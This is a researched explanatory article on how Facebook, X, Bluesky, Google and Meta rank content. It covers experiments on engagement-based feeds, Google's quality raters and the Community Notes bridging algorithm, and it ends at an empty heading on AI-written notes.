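On Instagram, the chronological feed increased content from untrustworthy sources by 22.1% from a base of 1.3%, and did not reduce uncivil content. It did not significantly change political polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes on either Facebook or Instagram.

The fall in uncivil content fits the complaints about MSI, since a formula that gives a comment 30 points will favour quarrels. The rise in untrustworthy sources does not fit the simple story that ranking by engagement spreads falsehoods and that a feed without it would be more accurate. People spent less time on the site, but if they read at the same speed, they still saw about a third more untrustworthy material in total.

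One reason is that the ranked feed had changed between 2018 and late 2020. Facebook had already removed downstream MSI for civic and health posts, was cutting the angry reaction's weight to zero at about the time the experiment began, and demoted content it judged harmful. The chronological feed did not rank posts, so it could not demote harmful ones.

A chronological feed also shows posts from connections that people made while a ranking was hiding most of those posts. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee observed that ranking gives "bad" friendships almost no downside, because users rarely see posts from people with whom they share no interests. The same presumably applies to groups and pages. Once the ranking is gone, a page that someone followed years ago and forgot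 can fill the feed by posting often. The effects of removing the ranking are therefore a poor guide to what a better ranking would do.

In a companion experiment, researchers kept the ranked feed but removed all reshared posts. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, which supports the internal findings about reshares. But political news fell by more than half, and participants knew less about the news. Guess explained that reliable sources are even more common among reshares than unreliable ones. A limit on resharing will therefore block a lot of accurate news along with false news, unless it distinguishes between sources or applies mainly to long or fast-moving chains, as the limits in Facebook's internal trial did.

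### The dispute over emergency measures

Another problem with the comparison is that Facebook changed the ranked feed again during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, which the original article did not report. Many aimed to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud, so the control group may have seen less misinformation than usual.

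Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to count views of links to more than a thousand news outlets. They classed an outlet as untrustworthy if Media Bias/Fact Check, a rating service, gave it a mixed or low score for factual reporting. From November 3, 2020 to March 8, 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. The results were similar with ratings from another service, NewsGuard.

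The chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content was 68.8% higher than the ranked feed's, which means the ranked feed's share was about 41% lower. As a rough calculation, if the emergency changes had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them it would have been only about 22% lower than the chronological feed's. Removing their effect would therefore shrink the difference by nearly half but not reverse it. The period Bagchi and colleagues identified covers only about the last seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks, which would make the correction smaller.

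However, the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Guess and colleagues counted any post from a source with at least two reports of misinformation, whereas Bagchi and colleagues counted links to rated news outlets that users had shared at least 100 times. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge in election falsehoods may have affected their estimate. Their 24% figure refers only to a temporary drop, so it cannot show how the 2018 feed would have compared with a chronological one.

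More precise dates for the measures would help, but Meta has not published the full list. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of them from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. Some demoted publishers with low scores for news quality. One measure demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud. Facebook withdrew it on November 30, then restored it for a few weeks after the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Other measures ended in December, also before the experiment did.

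Guess and colleagues stand by their results, and their article had warned that a different ranking system might have produced different ones. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, *Science* still published an editorial alongside the letter from Bagchi and colleagues because its editors wanted a more prominent caveat on the original conclusions. Evidence from both sides suggests that a ranked feed can reduce exposure to untrustworthy sources when its designers include that in the optimisation target.

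The finding of no effect on attitudes also has limits. Three months may be too short to change political views that people have held for years. Participants' friends still had ranked feeds, as Iyer (2023) notes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, so the ranking still influenced what reached the chronological group. A party that had turned to attacks because they spread would not soften its posts for a few thousand readers with chronological feeds, so the experiment could not detect the effect the Polish parties had described. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes the more general point that a ranking may affect attitudes indirectly by changing what people choose to write.

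### The feed since 2021

In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said that, for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), which examines the period that followed, notes that earlier research had not established whether Facebook's changes mainly affected untrustworthy sources or reduced the reach of all news pages. A feed with less news may contain less misinformation and still leave people worse informed, as the experiment without reshares suggests.

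As of March 2026, Meta describes a four-step process for ranking posts from a user's own connections, which begins by gathering every new post the user could see. It says machine-learning systems then help to show people the content that is "most valuable to them", and it explains which signals and predictions usually matter most. Even a complete list of predictions would not be enough to work out the order of a feed without the weight given to each one.

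## X and Bluesky: experiments on feeds ranked by engagement

Researchers needed Meta's cooperation to change what people saw on Facebook. On X, formerly Twitter, they can record a person's feed through a browser extension. Bluesky, a smaller network with open code, lets anyone build a feed for others to use. Several groups have used this access to compare feeds ranked by engagement with simpler ones.

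Critics of engagement ranking often conflate three complaints that need separate evidence. The studies of X and Bluesky give good evidence that engagement ranking favours hostile posts, mixed evidence on whether it shows people things they don't want, and almost no evidence on whether it spreads falsehoods.

### Anger on Twitter in 2023

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension covered each person's page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, reporting which emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted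 to see tweets like it.

The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. As a rough guide, if the scores followed bell curves, a difference of 0.47 would make a random tweet from the ranked feed angrier than one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for identical feeds.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
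|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see similar tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking also selected tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Readers felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other party after seeing them. GPT-4's ratings of the tweets' content, based on the text alone, were similar, so readers' own political bias is unlikely to explain the pattern.

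Milli and colleagues predicted that the ranked tweets would make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test rankings partly by whether users come back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

The evidence that people were dissatisfied with ranking is weaker, because they slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall and preferred the chronological ones only when the subject was politics. In Twitter's internal tests, ranking had increased the time people spent on the site. Revealed and stated preferences therefore disagreed most clearly about political tweets.

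The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% against 43%). They also had to consider every tweet, whereas someone scrolling a feed will skip many. As on Facebook, the ranking also influenced the chronological feed, so the full effect could be larger than the measured difference.

### What a reply tells the ranking

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) investigated why a feed might drift from what its users care about. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each user's "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts the user has chosen, and "For You" feed, which contains posts selected by X's ranking. Participants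 filled in a psychological questionnaire on 19 values, such as tolerance, humility and hedonism, and the researchers scored posts on the same values.

Posts from followed accounts matched users' stated values, but the values that the ranking amplified correlated negatively with those stated values, according to passages of the paper quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers' article for general readers in Fast Company Middle East, adds that the ranking was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about caring for people, being dependable and protecting nature.

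Participants mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of their interactions, but often went to posts that clashed with those values. The researchers concluded that X's ranking learned much more from these rare replies than from the many likes. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* overgeneralises the finding when it states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That applies to replies, not to engagement as a whole.

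A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how a few replies could have this effect. Suppose a user has 1,000 interactions, 68 of them replies, and that 70% of the replies but only 10% of the other interactions involve posts that clash with the user's values. Clashing posts then account for 14% of interactions. If a reply counts for 30 points, as a significant comment did on Facebook in 2018, and every other interaction counts for one, clashing posts account for 51% of the points. A system that learned from the points would treat the user as about equally interested in clashing and agreeable posts, even though most of the user's interactions are with agreeable ones.

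The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. This ratio doesn't show how badly the feed suited either group, since a ratio can be large just because the smaller number is close to zero. The researchers attribute the difference to Democrats' replies, which went to posts they objected to more strongly. Ziv Epstein was more cautious, telling 404 Media that X might also simply carry more right-wing content. The amplified values suggest a similar explanation. If the ranking promoted posts about tradition and order to everybody, the feed would probably suit Republicans better even if both parties replied in the same way.

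Because the study was observational, it could not show what would happen if replies counted for less. X has since tried something close to that. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that predicted replies had contributed most to "ragebait", posts that attract attention by making people angry. In July, he said, X had multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for posts from friends, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data in the post, but the change fits the researchers' explanation, since a reply to a friend is less likely to be an attack. Because of the change, the 2024 figures describe an older version of the feed.

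### Ranking by stated preference

An alternative to ranking by engagement is to ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the tweets they had already collected. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. They then built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, breaking ties at random.

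This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. However, it was less partisan almost entirely because it removed tweets by the other side, and less hostile because it removed attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level.

Suppose a ranked feed of ten tweets contains three attacks on the other party and two on the reader's own. The reader says they want to see the attacks on the other party but not those on their own. The new feed has three hostile tweets instead of five, which looks like a 40% improvement, but all three now attack the other party. The reader may also miss a justified criticism of their own party while still seeing an unfair attack on the other.

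The tweets available for selection may have made this worse. Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen about half of them, so participants had few chances to approve of a civil tweet from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell greatly and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not rise. Many tweets must have had equal scores for this to make so much difference, which suggests that a platform could reduce hostility considerably without overruling users' stated wishes. Nobody has shown that this would work with a platform's full supply of posts.

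Users could state general values once instead of judging every post. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave X users a slider for each of the 19 values and re-ranked posts according to their settings. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users could build feeds that reflected their chosen values. Participants recognised the intended feed 72.6% of the time when one value was active and 61.5% when several were, still better than chance.

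On average, the new order was almost unrelated to X's. Average agreement was 0.06 on a scale from −1 (the exact reverse) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (the same order), which means that a post ranked above another by values also ranked above it by engagement about 53% of the time. Agreement ranged from −0.57 to 0.67 across feeds.

A slider for "protecting nature" cannot distinguish a careful report on a river from an invented one. Epstein also told 404 Media that feeds built on values could become echo chambers.

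### Three feeds on Bluesky

The studies of X compared an existing ranking, whose exact workings the researchers did not control, with a simpler alternative. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) built their own feeds on Bluesky and assigned people to them at random. The experiment ran for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election and enrolled 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans.

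One group saw the newest posts first. The second saw an engagement-based feed, which favoured posts similar to those the participant had reacted to and to those popular across Bluesky. The third saw a "diversified extremity" feed, which started from the same predictions of engagement but changed the ranking of political posts. It demoted those from accounts that posted very often and those that software classed as toxic, and promoted those classed as constructive.

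Compared with the chronological feed, engagement ranking had its largest effects on moral outrage and political content. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports an increase of roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% increase in political posts after the election, so the 80% presumably refers to outrage. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts contained political language, and a 57.3% increase would take a feed from 24% political posts to about 38%.

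In a pilot by Brady and colleagues, software classed 2.9% of a week's English-language posts as toxic, compared with 4.3% of posts in a simulated feed ranked by engagement. That is a 48% increase, but only about one extra toxic post in every 70.

Popularity appears to have contributed more to toxicity than personal taste did. The toxic share peaked at 15.8% among posts from outside a user's network, where the ranking relied on popularity across Bluesky, and at 10% among posts from accounts the user followed. The out-of-network posts also came from strangers, so this comparison can't fully isolate the effect of popularity. It does fit the Facebook data on reshares, where greater distance from the original author was associated with lower quality.

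The diversified feed contained fewer toxic, outraged and political posts than the engagement feed. The experimental plan lists low toxicity as one of the ranking criteria, although Kellogg Insight treats the reduction as a by-product of giving extreme users less influence and states that nobody specifically told the algorithm to moderate content. A referee pointed out that a feed designed to reduce toxicity would almost automatically show less related content too. The result shows that the filter worked on a live network, but leaves open whether limiting prolific accounts would have been enough.

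Although the diversified feed promoted *constructive* posts, it unexpectedly showed slightly fewer of them than the engagement feed. Brady and colleagues traced this to two causes. About 10% of the posts that the software classed as constructive also expressed outrage, so the engagement feed amplified them along with other posts expressing outrage. The most prolific accounts also wrote more constructive posts than other users, as well as more toxic ones, so demoting these accounts removed some of both.

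Such findings depend heavily on the software that labels posts. The original classifier for posts about political groups agreed with human coders only 62% of the time. The team replaced it with a language model that agreed 80% of the time, but that figure may be inflated because the examples in the model's prompt came from the same set of human-coded posts used to test it.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) isolated one of these factors by changing the position of posts on X that expressed hostility towards the other party, rather than replacing the whole feed. This altered affective polarisation, or how much people dislike political opponents. The finding supports the view that the hostile posts themselves have an effect, whatever else a ranking does.

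### What the Bluesky feeds did to their readers

Each week, participants estimated how other people on Bluesky felt and behaved. Those with the engagement feed thought their network disliked the opposing party more, especially after the election.

Participants with the engagement feed thought toxic posts were less acceptable to others than participants with the chronological feed did, by about five points on a scale from −50 to 50. The researchers had expected people who saw more toxicity to think it more acceptable to others. Brady suggests that toxic posts often attract angry objections, which readers take as a sign of disapproval. Published accounts of the finding conflict. Kellogg Insight reports that people thought their network less tolerant than it was, which fits the survey figures, but Northwestern quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic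 posts.

The diversified feed made people's estimates of how much toxicity others tolerate more accurate by raising them. Its users also found toxic posts three to four points more acceptable themselves than users of the engagement feed did, so a more accurate picture of what others tolerate may not improve behaviour.

Before the election, users with the engagement-ranked feed estimated the toxic share of Bluesky posts 3.8 points lower than users with the chronological feed did, and the political share 3.2 points lower, although their own feeds contained more of both. The chronological group overestimated the political share by more than 30 points, so the engagement group's estimate of that share was slightly more accurate. Some of the overestimate may come from the survey question, which combined "moral or political topics".

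Participants did not significantly change what they liked, shared or posted. But they seldom interacted with the kinds of posts the experiment tracked, so it could have missed quite large changes. For most of these kinds, Brady and colleagues could rule out only falls of more than about 50% to 70%, or rises of more than about 100% to 175%. Engagement with moral or political posts could have risen by half without the team detecting it.

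After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did, which suggests that users don't need outrage to be happy. It is harder to judge whether they would stay, because the study required participants to log in twice a day and interact at least three times a week, so it did not measure ordinary use. Of the 1,834 people who opened their assigned feed, 1,475 completed enough of the study to count. The diversified group had the lowest dropout rate, at 17.2%, compared with 19.7% for the engagement group and 21.8% for the chronological group, but differences of this size could be due to chance.

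Bluesky's users lean left, and the number of daily posts grew more than tenfold between August and December 2024. The newcomers expressed somewhat more outrage than established users. These changes do not bias the comparison between feeds, because the three groups were assigned at random and used the same growing network. However, the percentages may not apply to a larger or more stable network.

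### Political opinions and the missing test of accuracy

Another experiment in *Nature* measured how X's ranking affected political views. Germain Gauthier of Bocconi University and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed, according to Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology. The experiment ran for seven weeks in 2023, Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports. Switching from the chronological to the ranked feed increased engagement and moved people's opinions in a conservative direction, most clearly on political priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine.

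Leaving the ranked feed had no comparable effect. This may help explain why the Facebook experiment, which only took people off a ranked feed, found no change in attitudes. A ranked feed can change a person's beliefs and the accounts they follow in ways that last after the ranking is removed. On X, people who left the ranked feed barely changed whom they followed, according to Nature Asia (2026).

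A move to the right does not in itself make people's views more or less accurate. The closest this experiment comes to measuring information quality is its analysis of the feeds, which found that X's ranking showed more posts from activists and demoted traditional news outlets. The effect on accuracy is unclear, since outlets vary in reliability and activists sometimes report things that newspapers miss.

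Neither Milli's participants nor the software used by Epstein and Brady judged whether a post was true. Their results on hostility don't show how ranking affects accuracy, because hostility and inaccuracy can move in opposite directions. Facebook's chronological feed, for example, showed fewer uncivil posts but more posts from untrustworthy sources.

An audit of accuracy could use Milli's paired design. For each user, researchers would collect the ranked and chronological feeds, match the links to ratings of news outlets, and compare the share of low-rated sources. This method would miss false claims in posts without links, and would count a true story from a low-rated outlet against the feed. A better audit would also have checkers assess a random sample of factual claims from each feed, without knowing which feed the claims came from.

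The diversified feed would be a good candidate for such a test, since it could either raise or lower accuracy. Demoting toxic posts might remove some false accusations. But the plan classed any account that posted more than five times in 24 hours as a "superposter", and many newspapers post more often than that. If the feed treated newspapers like other superposters, it would also have demoted their political reporting.

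An experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues did look at the accuracy of participants' beliefs. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports that simple changes to how an algorithm selected content could make these beliefs more accurate and less polarised. Burton and colleagues expect platforms to hesitate to make changes that threaten the business of selling attention, and suggest that regulation may be necessary.

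## Google's raters and X's Community Notes: two checks on popularity

Google and X both have ways to judge content by more than the number of people who react to it. Google still relies heavily on clicks, but it also pays people to rate search results according to a published guideline. These raters have to find out who is behind a page, which most visitors never do. X asks volunteers to write short corrections to posts, and shows the ones approved by raters who usually disagree. This system still relies heavily on votes, but its formula discounts approval from a single political camp.

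### What Google learns from clicks

Much of what outsiders know about Google's ranking comes from the antitrust case *United States v. Google*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) held that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search and found that user data improves results at every stage of search. A second opinion, on remedies, followed in September 2025. According to passages quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, this data pairs each query with what the user did next: which link they clicked, how long they hovered over a result, and whether and how quickly they came back from a page. Navboost, one of Google's ranking systems, learns from 13 months of this data, an amount that Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect.

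Google depended on clicks partly because its systems could not interpret documents well. *Here's Why Scale Is Vital for Search Engines*, an extract from the plaintiffs' arguments, quotes an internal document that describes clicks as a way around "our inability to understand documents". Google's newer models interpret text far better, but they still learn partly from search logs.

When someone quickly returns to the search results, the page they visited has usually disappointed them. Clicks are therefore good evidence of broken links, misleading titles and pages on the wrong subject, but poor evidence of falsehoods, because someone who believes a page about a fake cure has no reason to go back to the results.

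### What the raters score

Google employs thousands of raters through contractors. Shepard (2024), in *Introducing the Google Page Quality Rating Scorecard*, puts the number at over 10,000, and TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026) puts it at about 16,000. The raters follow a guideline of more than 180 pages, in which Google (2025) asks them for two separate scores. "Needs Met", which runs from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets, measures how well a result serves someone who typed a particular query. "Page Quality", which runs from Lowest to Highest, depends mainly on the page itself. An excellent encyclopedia article about jaguars deserves a high Page Quality score, but a low Needs Met score if the user is looking for a Jaguar dealer.

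To rate Page Quality, raters consider the author's experience and expertise, the site's authority on the subject, and above all trust. Trust comes first because a site can have the other qualities and still be dishonest. A financial scam, for example, is untrustworthy even if an expert in scams runs it. Raters look at what a site says about itself, what independent sources say about it, and what the page contains. They apply stricter standards to "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where bad information could harm people's health, finances or safety, or society. A patient's experience may be enough for an account of living with cancer, but advice on treating it requires medical expertise, and a page that contradicts well-established expert consensus should score low.

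Google uses the scores to test changes to its ranking. Raters assess the results that the current and proposed versions return for a sample of queries, and engineers compare the two sets of scores. Google also trains ranking models on the scores. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes one such model, RankEmbed, which learns mainly from 70 days of search logs and raters' scores.

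Google says that no single rating directly changes a page's position. In May 2026, its search representative John Mueller also said that the guideline is "not a guide for search ranking", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). Both statements are compatible with the court's account. The software learns from many raters' scores what good results look like and applies that to pages no rater has seen, rather than looking up the score a rater gave a particular page.

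Raters can check whether a site names its owners, whether an author has the qualifications they claim, whether other sources accuse a shop of fraud, and whether a page contradicts the advice of major health bodies, but they cannot repeat an experiment, confirm that a reviewer tested a product, or settle a dispute between specialists. A newspaper's good reputation also won't help them spot a new error in its reporting.

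Reputation also depends partly on popularity. In its guideline, Google tells raters to search the web for independent opinions of a site, and well-known sites have more of these. Google also tells them not to treat a small site's lack of reputation as a bad sign, but such a site still has less evidence in its favour. Google publishes the guideline but not the raters' scores, so outsiders cannot measure how often highly rated pages are accurate.

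### How X chooses which notes to show

X says it publishes the code and ratings behind Community Notes, with new data every day, so anyone can check why a particular note did or did not appear. The programme began in January 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works today. Contributors need a verified phone number, at least six months of activity and a clean record. They start by rating other people's notes, and can write their own once enough of their ratings have matched the eventual outcome. A contributor who finds a post misleading writes a note, usually with a link to a source. Others rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and if it passes the test, everyone sees it under the post.

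At first, a note passed if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Contributors tended to approve of notes by their own side, so whichever side turned up in greater numbers could win. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, a form of *bridging*, or ranking by approval from people who usually disagree. The software predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

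A rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful. The general mean μ reflects how generous raters are overall, and the rater term *i*ᵤ reflects how generous this rater is. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's viewpoint, which raises the predicted rating when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The note term *i*ₙ is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and it serves as the note's score.

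Nobody labels raters as left or right. The software finds the values for all the terms that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each mean, rater and note term, but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. Because the penalty on viewpoints is five times smaller, the software attributes approval to shared opinions wherever it can, and credits the note only with what those opinions cannot explain. In the 2022 version, a note needed a score of at least 0.40 to appear. A score of −0.08 or less marked it as not helpful, and notes in between waited for more ratings.

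In an invented example with two notes, the software has already placed the left camp at −1 and the right camp at +1, μ is 0.2, and all raters are equally generous, so *i*ᵤ is 0.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the left | 90 of 90 | 8 of 10 |
| Helpful ratings from the right | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Overall approval | 90% | 80% |
| Result under the old 84% rule | Shown | Not shown |
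| Note's viewpoint, *f*ₙ | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's score, *i*ₙ | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Result under the 0.40 threshold | Not shown | Shown |

For note A, a left-wing rater's predicted rating is 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1, and a right-wing rater's is 0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.5) = 0. Both match the actual ratings. The penalties would change either score by less than 0.01. In this simple case, the score is the average of the two camps' approval rates minus 0.2. Note A would need support from the right to score higher, and another 10,000 supporters on the left would not help.

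The software then runs a second time without unreliable raters. In the 2022 version, it dropped anyone whose early ratings matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time, and the filters removed about half of all raters and ratings. Only the first five ratings of a note, made before the note had a public status, counted towards a rater's record, so raters could not improve their record by copying that status. Using only early ratings protects some of the independence that the Music Lab participants lost when they saw download counts, although a rater can still do well by guessing what others will approve.

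Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) criticise another feature of the formula: after accounting for viewpoint, it gives every remaining rater equal influence on a note's score, however well that rater tells good notes from poor ones. This slows agreement and lets careless or strategic raters distort the score. Goyal and colleagues propose estimating how well each rater makes this distinction and giving more influence to those who make it well.

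Organised voting can remove a note that is already visible. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* reports that a correction to an unsupported story about Jacqueline Kennedy became visible within about three hours. The account behind the story, Shadow of Ezra, then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and after about a day the note was no longer visible. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals from this Telegram channel and one other.

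### Accuracy and effects on readers

The notes that do appear seem to be accurate, at least on subjects with established evidence. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Vaccine claims are easier to check than most political ones, because health agencies and published trials have already addressed many of them. Mohammadi and colleagues cite earlier work in which contributors' verdicts on posts often agreed with those of professional fact-checkers.

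Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, showed random groups of Twitter users a misleading tweet with or without its note, and asked whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. In December 2021, notes chosen by the new type of formula reduced agreement by 41%, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. In April 2022, the reduction was about 26%. The December figure probably overstates the formula's effect, because the team used that survey to choose between candidate formulas. The April survey also included some notes that had scored too low to appear on Twitter.

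These surveys do not test whether the notes are accurate, since a false but convincing note would also reduce agreement with the tweet. The result also depended on the question's wording, as notes had no significant effect when the team asked whether the tweet was "accurate". Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers accepted the correction but still thought the tweet expressed a larger truth.

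Notes also make people less likely to spread a post. In Twitter's A/B tests, users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts than users who did not. Studies that measure a post's overall spread find larger effects. Miller and colleagues cite one that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared, and another that found an average reduction in spread of 62%. These figures are probably higher because each lost repost also means fewer people see the post and can repost it themselves. However, research cited by Mohammadi and colleagues found 13.2% more anger and 16% more moral outrage in the replies once a note was visible. A feed that rewards replies could promote the post as a result.

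### Late notes and missing notes

Most notes appear too late to reach most of a post's readers. Mohammadi and colleagues analysed all 1.6 million notes from the first four years and found that notes took an average of 26 hours to become visible. For notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports a median of about six hours to a verdict. The system may have become faster, but the median is also lower because very late notes affect it less than they affect an average. In another study cited by Mohammadi and colleagues, notes took 15 hours on average, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. If a note halves the later spread, it prevents only about 10% of the total views.

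Over those four years, only 8.3% of proposed notes ever appeared, and only 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note received a visible one. Users proposed 90 notes on Donald Trump's August 2023 post of his police mugshot, and none appeared. Many rejected notes deserved to fail, and a large number only argue that a post needs no note. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election never appeared.

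The result was similar in the 2026 midterms. The rating service NewsGuard identified posts making false election claims on X and found that 93.1% carried no note and only 13 had one, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Elon Musk, who owns X, had spread at least four of the false claims, all without a note. NewsGuard chose the claims, so its percentage is not an estimate for all election posts, but the claims were prominent and had drawn millions of interactions.

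The design keeps the share of visible notes low. Wojcik and colleagues accepted that the formula would miss good notes in order to avoid showing bad ones. R Street describes a later safeguard that blocks notes whose early support comes mostly from one side, even if they have dozens of mostly positive ratings. Other notes never attract enough raters.

### Meta replaces its fact-checkers

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with notes. Mark Zuckerberg said that fact-checking had led to "too much censorship", a claim that professional fact-checkers reject. Meta began testing notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads on March 18, using X's open-source algorithm, according to The Log Out Report. According to Meta's account in the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), each note must include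 one link, and contributors cannot add notes to advertisements.

Before the change, Meta demoted posts that fact-checkers had rated false, but it said in March 2025 that a note would not reduce a post's distribution. A post with a note can therefore keep its place in an engagement-based ranking, and the note affects its spread only if readers decide not to share the post.

By September 2026, Meta's Community Notes had more than 1.4 million contributors and over 50,000 published notes. Meta said more than 200 million people in the US had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this is only about 0.036 published notes per contributor. That ratio alone doesn't prove the system is failing, because most members of any volunteer project do little. The more serious objection is that Meta's figures don't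 show how many false posts went without a note or how long the notes took.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, started from the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked and found notes on just 3% of them. This comparison favours the professionals because it leaves out any posts that only volunteers caught, but it still shows that the notes did not replace that website's work. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*, found that Meta's notes corrected politicians during the midterms, the first nationwide US vote since the change, but were not always fact checks.

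Meta is now testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there too. Its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, has urged the company to keep professional fact-checking alongside notes (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026).

### Volunteers and professionals compared

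Visible notes and professional fact-checks usually agree when they cover the same claim, so accuracy is not the main reason to prefer one over the other. Some notes appear before any fact-checker has published, but the volunteers still have to wait for one another's ratings. Replies are much faster than notes or fact-checks. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study of 2.2 million posts in which 99.3% of the misleading ones received a debunking reply within two hours, compared with about 24 hours for a note. But most readers never see those replies, and nothing marks which ones are correct.

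Volunteers and experts differ in what they check as well as how much. Volunteers concentrate on large, influential accounts, while experts more often check smaller ones. Volunteers can work in more languages and cost the platform far less. But they choose their own subjects, and a post may never reach someone with the knowledge to check it.

The best argument for notes is trust. Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought that fact-checkers favour one side. A correction from fellow users, some of them political opponents, is harder to dismiss as the work of a hostile institution. Other research found that people trust notes more than plain misinformation labels, probably because a note explains what is wrong. However, trust in notes also differs by party. In the Birdwatch surveys, nearly 80% of Democrats but only close to half of Republicans found the chosen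 notes helpful.

Community Notes also depend on the professional fact-checking they are supposed to replace. One in twenty notes explicitly cites a fact-checking source, and the share is higher for sensitive topics. This figure understates the dependence, because many other notes link to news reports by journalists who investigated the same claim. If fact-checkers publish less because Meta has withdrawn funding, volunteers will have less to cite.

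### AI-written notes

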